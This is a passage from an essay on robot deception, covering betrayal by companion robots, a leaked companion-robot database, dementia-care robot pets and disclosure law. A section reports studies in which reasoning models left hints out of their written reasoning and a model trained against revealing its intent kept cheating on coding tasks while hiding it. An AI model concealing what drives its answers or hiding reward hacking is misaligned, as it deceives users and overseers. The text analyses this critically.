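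### Why Danaher calls it betrayal

Danaher starts from Bridewell and Isaac's general rule that deception may be permissible if its ulterior purpose serves a greater good. A company that secretly films people for marketing insights could hardly justify its deception this way, but a government trying to predict a terrorist attack might, subject to the usual objections to surveillance. Danaher thinks the rule is too lenient for some robots, however.

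His reason comes from *On Betrayal* (2017) by the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin and thick relations. A market exchange is a thin relation, in which a contract sets what each side owes and for how long. Families and friendships are thick relations, which have no fixed term or particular purpose. Their "glue", as Margalit calls it, is a sense of belonging, a shared history and a shared meaning. People in a thick relation owe each other loyalty, so they must protect each other's interests and not work against them.

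Margalit describes betrayal as the ungluing of a thick relation. Anything that gives someone good reason to re-evaluate what the relation meant can count as betrayal. The betrayer typically keeps up the signs of closeness while acting with someone else against the relation, as in an affair.

Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots. Companies sell companion and care robots for this role, and he thinks they shouldn't escape the duties that go with it just because the companion is a machine. A robot that shares someone's days, laughs with her and helps her out can also form the bond such a relation needs over time, though a robot barista probably can't. If a companion robot has a thick relation with its user and hides a capacity in a way that undermines that relation, it breaches its duty of loyalty. Appeals to the greater good then carry less weight, much as many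 of us would hesitate to report our own son for petty vandalism.

This would explain why a spying robot seems worse than a spying phone. The robot builds up closeness first and then abuses it. (Of the deceptions in the survey by Rosero and colleagues, people disapproved most of the hidden camera, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*.)

Danaher expects companion robots to deceive outsiders now and then out of loyalty to their users, like a father who covers for his son. He says that a manufacturer can't claim this loyalty because only the user shares a history with the robot. But a teenager might tell the family robot that she has been skipping school, and her father might then ask it where she has been. Danaher says that a robot with several users is no different from a person with several friends. That is mostly fair, although users may own the robot and be able to erase its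 memory, which is not usually true of friends.

### Who is the betrayer?

Betrayal typically involves a third party, and Danaher's Cyrano question, about whose motives a robot's signals really serve, is a way of looking for one. Unlike the lover in an affair, this third party may supply the betrayer's words, as Cyrano does when he writes Christian's letters to Roxane. The company behind a robot may both shape what it says and receive what it records. Roxane learns too late that she loved the man who wrote the letters, and a lonely user might similarly learn that what the robot told her came from a marketing department.

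It is unclear whether the robot itself can betray anyone. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans have thick relations, and Danaher replies by appealing to ethical behaviourism. But even a robot with real affection might not be a betrayer. A woman who learns at forty that a hospital swapped her with another baby has good reason to re-evaluate her relation with her parents, yet they haven't betrayed her. Betrayal seems to require someone who owed loyalty and could have been loyal. If a stranger reads your diary, the diary hasn't betrayed you, and a robot that uploads recordings because of its factory settings is more like the diary than like an unfaithful husband. Danaher also considers a more autonomous robot that hides its own aims, which would be a better candidate for a betrayer.

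For most robots, that leaves the manufacturer. Danaher says that manufacturers are outsiders to the thick relation but must not shirk its duties. Outsiders don't normally have those duties, so he needs another reason why manufacturers have them.

A company that says its robot keeps no recordings, and then keeps them, has broken a promise, whatever the robot feels. Consumer law can deal with some of these cases, and Hartzog (2015) called for a "light but steady response" to consumer robotics from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But promises cover only what companies choose to say, and a robot that looks away makes no promise in words. Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found in *Promises, Promises* that social robots vary widely in how, and how far, they communicate their intelligent features.

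Fiduciary duties, which Danaher discusses briefly, are a better model. These are the duties of loyalty that the law imposes on lawyers, trustees and company directors. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets betrays the client even if they never liked each other, because the client had to reveal those secrets to get help. Someone who relies on a care robot is in much the same position as the client. Danaher points out that fiduciary duties currently cover only a narrow range of professional relations, but lawmakers could extend them. He also worries that relying on them would overlook the benefits of having thick relations with robots. That may be so, but those benefits don't affect why it is wrong for a robot to spy on someone.

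The alternative matters because Danaher's argument has a condition, which he calls an irony. He says that if all relations between humans and robots are fake, we can't easily explain the special harm of robot betrayal. But when an undercover police officer befriends an activist to inform on her, the friendship is fake from the start, which arguably makes the betrayal worse. Danaher could answer that the officer was at least capable of real friendship. The people who run the company are also capable of it, though, and they chose to sell an imitation. We can therefore condemn the hidden camera without deciding whether Turkle is right about simulated feelings.

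Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, argues that robots can't be friends. The paper draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman and on research into "passing", in which people hide a stigmatised identity to avoid discrimination. People who pass tend to stop with those they want as friends, as when a gay man who otherwise passes as straight tells a potential friend about his experiences. Coggins concludes that friendship requires honest disclosure of one's own life, and that a robot can't offer this because it has never experienced anything. Robots also almost always send their manufacturers what users tell them, so calling robots friends would legitimise surveillance.

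Danaher draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks that treating the robot as a friend lets us condemn the spying. But if Coggins is right about how common such spying is, few robots now on sale would qualify as loyal friends.

### What opening the case can show

Danaher seems to use different standards of evidence for cameras and feelings. He says a robot's construction can't override complete and consistent behaviour as evidence of what it feels, but he condemns the robot with averted eyes because of a camera inside it. These positions are compatible up to a point, because filming and transmitting are things a robot does, and instruments can detect them. He also says we should rely on outward behaviour "in the absence of evidence for a hidden capacity or state", so he doesn't exclude such evidence.

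But the circuit diagram that reveals the camera might also show that a timer triggers the robot's sighs, the kind of fact Smids uses to argue against robot pain. Danaher would have to say that a robot's construction is good evidence about cameras but poor evidence about feelings. This is defensible, because we know how cameras work but not what feelings require. It is also more modest than claiming that behaviour always outweighs construction as evidence.

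Danaher's own test of consistency raises a harder problem. A robot fails the test if it shows affection but also acts against its user's interests, as a companion does when it secretly sends its user's confidences to advertisers. If the uploads count as behaviour, the robot's behaviour never consistently showed affection, and perhaps there was no thick relation to betray. Danaher could reply that an unfaithful husband may still love his wife. That would help with a robot that lapsed once, but not with one that had uploaded everything from the start.

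### The toy that promised to keep secrets

In August 2026 a reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko, a companion robot made by Energize Lab, and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When asked whether it shared what it heard, the robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes security researcher Sammy Azdoufal had a complete transcript, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

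Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles. Energize Lab's service had analysed conversations to record people's ages, relationships and personality traits. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". When Azdoufal searched for "suicide", the database returned passages in which users asked about death.

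The robot's answer was misleading even before Azdoufal got in, because the service was already storing the conversation. The answer was therefore a signal that violated a normal expectation. Even if the company's terms disclosed the storage, a child would be more likely to believe the robot than to read them.

It is less clear whether the answer served an ulterior end. The security hole did nothing for the company, so the leak itself looks like negligence and doesn't meet Danaher's definition. A language model generates Eiliko's replies, and perhaps nobody chose this one. Still, reassurance keeps people talking, and what they say is valuable. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) warns that toy companies can use children's data to make their products more addictive, promote upgrades or supply data brokers, but it doesn't show what Energize Lab did with its profiles. The reassurance meets the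 definition if the profiles helped to sell things or to keep lonely people talking, but not if they only helped the robot to remember birthdays. The company has declined to answer questions about the exposed data, so the charge of deception remains unproven. A fiduciary duty would cover the leak either way, because it requires anyone entrusted with secrets to protect them as well as not sell them.

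Azdoufal also showed that the Cyrano question can apply literally, by remotely changing the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter Martha, said that a car crash had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once, in which case even the maker might not know whose motives the robots were serving.

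Written disclosure doesn't always reach the person who needs it. Miko, which makes robots for children, advertises "No hidden data practices" and says that it stores no voice recordings. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal noted that Miko's privacy policy allows it to collect data on "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after a customer last uses the product. Their staff monitored a Miko 3's network traffic and found that thousands of recordings of the toy's replies to children were publicly accessible. These recordings were of the robot, not the children, so they don't directly contradict Miko's claim about voice recordings, but a reply can reveal a lot about what the child asked.

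Gadget Review's *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* reports that the Miko 3 tells children "your thoughts and feelings are safe with me". A parent who reads the policy can discount this, but a child knows only what the robot says. Visitors are in a similar position with the household robot in *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, a July 2026 episode of Kim Komando's technology show. The robot's fine print discloses that a person may be watching through its cameras, but guests don't get to read it.

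### Reasoning that leaves something out

A language model can give a misleading picture of how it reached an answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers expect that reasoning to include whatever determined the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested that expectation in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

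Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that admitted it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned the hints in less than 2 percent of cases.

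Danaher's definition is about robots, so it applies here only by analogy, but most of it fits. The written reasoning is a signal, it violates a normal expectation, and it conceals something about the model. But the experiments don't show an ulterior end. The reward depended on the chosen answer, so leaving out the hint did not increase it. The model may have learned to leave it out from human explanations, which seldom list everything that influenced the writer. Sharkey and Sharkey would presumably still say that a reader who trusted the reasoning had been deceived.

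Leaving something out is different when it earns a reward. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated often. The omission helped it earn reward, and earning reward is plausibly an ulterior end, even on a modest view of what goals an algorithm can have. The developers did not share that end, since they were trying to stop the cheating.

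## When robot deception does harm, and what could prevent it

Misleading people isn't always wrong. Doctors give placebos, friends tell white lies, and an audience can enjoy a robot's stage act while wondering how the trick works. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this, but they think deception by a robot is wrong when it is likely to harm individuals or society. They defend this test against two rival tests.

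### Three tests of wrongness

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about robot pets in 2002, set the strictest test. He holds that we have a duty to see the world as it is. A person who imagines she has a relationship with a robot therefore does something wrong, however happy it makes her, and so do the designers who encourage her. In a later paper on care for older people, Robert and Linda Sparrow add that people want somebody to care about them. A robot can't care, so it can satisfy that wish only by deluding them.

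This explains why we might pity someone who is perfectly content with a false friend. But it is an odd duty to impose on Maria, whose illness prevents her from seeing the world as it is. Perhaps the duty falls on her carers instead, but then every time she asks about her husband, they would have to tell her that he is dead.

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deception by a robot is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit. On this view, a company that uses a robot's charm to sell upgrades does wrong, but a nurse who gives a distressed patient a robot seal does not. Deception can still do harm when the motives are good. If a care home buys robot cats out of kindness and relatives then visit less because the residents seem to have company, the residents are worse off even though nobody has exploited them.

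Sharkey and Sharkey can condemn this outcome because they judge a deception by its likely effects, regardless of intent. Their test is harder to apply to a hidden camera whose pictures nobody ever looks at. Most people would object to the camera, but the damage is difficult to identify. Sharkey and Sharkey could count the loss of privacy as a harm in itself, and in discussing regulation they do want makers to show that a robot won't "derogate any human rights". Counting that loss makes the test more plausible, but the test then no longer depends only on predictions of how people will fare.

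### Believing that a robot cares, and overrating its judgement

Sharkey and Sharkey describe two kinds of harm, one of which comes from believing that a robot cares. A baby left with a robot for long periods might not form a secure attachment to the people who look after her. A child whose robot companion always agrees with her might miss out on the give and take of friendship with other children, and might tell it secrets that a company then uses to sell her things. Older people might neglect human company or worry about the robot's welfare.

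They call the risks to babies and to children with robot companions speculative, because nobody could ethically run the experiments. Instead they cite children in Romanian orphanages who had little human contact, and Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys that had only wire or cloth "mothers". This evidence is alarming, but the orphans suffered from too little human care, and nobody had to deceive them about a carer for that to happen. The evidence therefore supports a rule against replacing human care, whether or not the child is deceived. The dangerous false belief may well be an adult's, for example a parent who wrongly thinks the robot is looking after the baby properly.

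There is better evidence that people become attached to robots, though it does not show whether these attachments do harm. Toddlers bonded with a social robot over five months in a day-care centre, and adults have become attached to bomb disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners.

The other kind of harm comes from overrating a robot's judgement. If a robot seems to understand people, a school or care home may leave it to make decisions it can't make well. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot minding a child who picks up a pair of scissors. She may be starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster, and programmers can't anticipate every case like this. An education authority that is short of staff may overlook the problem even if teachers see it.

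James Berzuk and colleagues note in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that, in experiments, people have followed robots' guidance to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn in a staged evacuation. They also criticise Danaher for worrying too little about superficial state deception. You may trust a robot too much if its manner makes you think that it understands your situation, whereas painted eyes that make you think it is watching will at worst make you too careful.

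Sætra (2020), in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, is concerned more with people in general than with vulnerable groups. He calls social robots parasitic because they exploit social responses that evolved for other purposes. People cooperate partly because they can trust one another's signals, and Sætra fears that deceptive robots will erode this trust more widely. That would be a serious harm even if no individual user had cause for complaint, but it is also the hardest harm to test for. People might instead learn to discount a robot's smile while still trusting other people's, much as they discount the politeness of recorded phone messages.

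### How people judge the three types

Rosero and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether people judge Danaher's three types of deception differently. They analysed answers from 498 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person read Maria's story, Anita's story or a third, in which Alex rents a holiday house in an area with recent robberies and a cleaning robot there records video without Alex's knowledge. The table gives average ratings for the 496 people included in the paper's own table.

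| Story | Type of deception | Readers | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to +100) | Answered "yes, deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | External state | 169 | 62.4 | 22.7 | 93 |
| Alex | Hidden state | 161 | 78.3 | −74.6 | 117 |
| Anita | Superficial state | 166 | 60.4 | −39.3 | 92 |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint of soreness about equally deceptive, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. So they don't equate being deceptive with being wrong. But they disagreed a good deal, especially about the lie to Maria, where the standard deviation of the approval ratings was 59.4.

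The researchers expected more readers to be unsure about Anita's robot than about Maria's, because philosophers disagree about superficial state deception. The number was the same for both robots, at 38. But Anita's story states that the robot can't have feelings, which already settles the point on which Turkle and Danaher disagree.

Many readers also blamed someone besides the robot for the hidden recording. Of the 161 who read Alex's story, 111 said the owner or manager of the property was engaged in deception too, and only 32 blamed nobody besides the robot. Of the 169 who read Maria's story, 132 named nobody else. This fits Danaher's concern with whose purposes a robot serves, although the owner or manager is an obvious person to suspect in a rented house.

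The study's main weakness, which Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, is that it uses only one story for each type of deception. Maria's robot lies to spare her pain. Alex's robot films a guest, apparently for the owner, and Anita's robot gets out of heavy work that another employee then has to do. Readers may have been judging the motive, the setting or the outcome rather than the type of deception. A robot that told Maria her savings were safe while its owner stole them would also commit external state deception, and presumably few people would approve. To separate the effect of the type from these other factors, researchers would need several stories of each type, with kind and selfish versions.

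Alex's story is also a doubtful example of its type. The robot fails to mention its camera, but it doesn't deny having one or turn its eyes away, so it arguably gives no misleading signal of the kind that Danaher's definition requires. When the researchers asked readers which behaviour they had been judging, only 97 of the 161 explicitly named the recording.

### Robot pets in dementia care

The reactions of people who read stories online are poor evidence of how someone with dementia experiences a robot. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants. The robots gave many signs of life. One swayed slightly as if breathing, others had a simulated heartbeat, and a robot called Ryan said that it was hungry. Some participants took the robots to be alive. One called a motionless robot dog "dead, poor old sod". A woman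 with severe dementia tried to undress a crying robot baby, apparently to check its nappy. Others became distressed because they thought that a meowing robot cat wanted something they couldn't provide.

Beliefs also shifted from day to day, or within a single conversation. One patient told Paro "I love you" but remarked, while scratching its tummy, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Like Hornsby, Wang and colleagues distinguish people who knowingly play along with a robot from people who are mistaken about it. Wang and colleagues explain the mistake as a quick impression that the robot is alive, which people don't correct through slower reflection.

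The review provides strong evidence that some people form false beliefs, but it can't show how often this happens or which features cause it. Carers and researchers supplied most of the reports. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff first introduced the robot, and none reported telling participants afterwards what it was. The benefits are uncertain too. Many studies described better moods or less loneliness, but only nine measured changes numerically, and several of those improvements were not statistically significant.

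What staff say about a robot may matter as much as its design. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes that used inexpensive robot cats and dogs. Staff often let residents decide for themselves whether a pet was real. When a resident, Elisabeth, asked if the cat was alive, her care worker, Flora, didn't say. When Elisabeth asked whether it peed indoors, Flora said, "No, he does not pee inside", and when Elisabeth offered it food, Flora said he didn't eat any. Elisabeth was soon stroking the cat and imitating its purr. Flora's answers were true, but they let Elisabeth go on thinking that the cat was alive. In that way they resemble the car salesman's paltering, though Flora's motive was much kinder.

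This approach didn't always work. Another worker told a resident called Dora at the start that the cat was a robot. Dora later noticed that its ears felt oddly plastic and suggested taking it to a vet, and the worker played along. When Dora realised that the cat wasn't real, she asked, "But why are you tricking me?" Telling her at the start hadn't stopped her from believing the cat was real, and playing along probably made the discovery more hurtful.

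Residents could enjoy a robot pet without believing it was alive, and believing it didn't guarantee that they would enjoy the pet. One woman worried that a robot cat was hungry or in pain because it meowed, and was content with it only after staff turned off the sound. In studies covered by *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, some people refused a robot cat because they didn't want to be responsible for it.

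Persson and colleagues found that care workers often responded to residents' emotions instead of making sure residents knew what the robot was. The care professionals in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* likewise cared more about residents' wellbeing than about whether the robots deceived them. This is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's test. But calm residents also make the staff's work easier, so staff judgement shouldn't be the only evidence. Staff can also notice a smile more easily than a slow decline in family visits.

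### Does it help to say "I am a robot"?

The obvious remedy is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The British principles that Sorell and Draper commented on come from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, and include the demand that robots' "machine nature should be made transparent". Matthias Scheutz, who writes about one-sided emotional bonds with robots, suggested that the law require a robot to continually remind its user that it is a machine without emotions.

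These reminders would correct fewer mistakes than one might expect. Anita already knew that her colleague was a robot. Sætra calls this partial deception, in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still respond to it as they would to a social partner. The children who went back to playing with Cog after learning how it worked did much the same. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders would prevent attachment, and they worry that they would spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet.

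Berzuk and colleagues approach the problem through informed consent, the principle that people should understand the risks of something before they agree to it. A patient who consents to a "tissue removal" without realising she will lose an organ has received information but not understood it. People also have to be able to act on what they know. *Knowledge Isn't Power* describes an experiment in which participants doing a tedious task knew they could quit at any time, but nearly half obeyed when a robot urged them to continue. Some said this was because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected.

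The law already protects some people from choices they are free to make. Bars, for example, owe their customers a duty of care because they profit from selling drinks that weaken people's judgement. Berzuk and colleagues think companies that profit from a robot's social appeal should face similar duties. They believe every social robot creates some false impressions, so they advise designers to limit those impressions to matters with little bearing on the user's decision. On that advice, a robot cat could purr, provided its owner understood what its microphone recorded.

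### Making companies justify the deception

Sharkey and Sharkey also put more of the responsibility on companies. They argue that a robot can't be responsible, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do, and that users may have little choice about responding to a machine that seems to need them. They conclude that developers and sellers share responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it.

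Sharkey and Sharkey's main proposal resembles drug approval. A manufacturer would have to provide evidence that its robot didn't cause psychological harm. For babies, young children and vulnerable older people, a ban would apply until someone produced convincing evidence of benefit. A quality mark would identify robots that had passed ethical checks. They also want laws to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to sell them things, and closer scrutiny of advertising, such as the claim that a toy robot called Cozmo had "real emotions".

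This is workable for older people if the trials last long enough to detect fewer visits from relatives as well as better moods. But Sharkey and Sharkey say that the most revealing experiments on children would be unethical, so if regulators insisted on that evidence, no company could ever supply it. The resulting permanent ban may be right for robot nannies but seems harsh for a toy that a child uses for half an hour after school. For such toys, it would be fairer to require ordinary trials of normal use.

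Bans also have drawbacks. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 248 publications on care for older people. It lists as hazards both deception about personal bonds that don't exist and the failure to use robots that would have helped.

Babel and colleagues offer designers a scale of deception and ask them to justify the level they choose.

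| Level | What the machine does | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims no human qualities | Cleaning and delivery robots |
| 1 | Has humanlike features but makes clear that it is a machine | Most uses |
| 2 | Presents itself as having aims of its own and doesn't correct the user | Exercise coaches, teaching aids for children |
| 3 | Claims feelings, beliefs or a lasting self | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

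A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from level 0 to level 3. If it adds that it is a robot and can't really love anything, it drops to level 1. Babel and colleagues want users or their guardians to consent at every level, in a proper conversation about aims, methods and risks, and don't accept a clause in a user agreement as a substitute.

The scale is useful for questioning humanlike features that designers add out of habit. But it measures only how far a machine presents itself as being like a person, so it largely misses hidden capacities. A silent vacuum cleaner stays at level 0 however many pictures it takes. Rosero and colleagues recount how test versions of the Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner captured images of people at home, including on the toilet, and some of the images later leaked onto social media. The maker, iRobot, said that the people had agreed to this in user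 agreements.

Consent is also hard to reconcile with the emergencies at level 3. A robot might tell a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die". The plea may not work if she has agreed beforehand that the robot may pretend to have feelings. If she hasn't agreed, nobody can carefully discuss consent with her during the crisis.

### What disclosure laws cover

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty covers physical robots that run on AI, but the exception would often apply to a plastic humanoid in a shop. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is meant for them.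 But the simple robot cats in the Swedish care homes respond to touch with preset sounds and movements, and probably don't count as AI systems. If they don't, Article 50 would not protect some of the people most likely to mistake a machine for an animal.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must give clear notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial, and by default must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law defines a companion chatbot by its humanlike conversation and ability to sustain a relationship, so a robot can qualify. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt only if they neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke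 emotional responses. A talking companion such as Eiliko would probably fall under the law, but a robot cat that only purrs would not.

Both disclosure duties mainly address one kind of superficial state deception, the impression that a machine is human. They don't require Maria's robot to tell the truth about her husband, or stop a robot that has disclosed it is a machine from saying it is lonely. Article 50 also covers some hidden capacities, because organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or categorise people from biometric data must generally tell the people concerned. Ordinary hidden cameras fall under privacy law.

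Article 5 of the AI Act is potentially broader. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Babel and colleagues think machines at level 3 may already breach it. The ban could apply to any of Danaher's three types of deception, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least likely. There is still little evidence that attachment to robots is likely to cause such harm.
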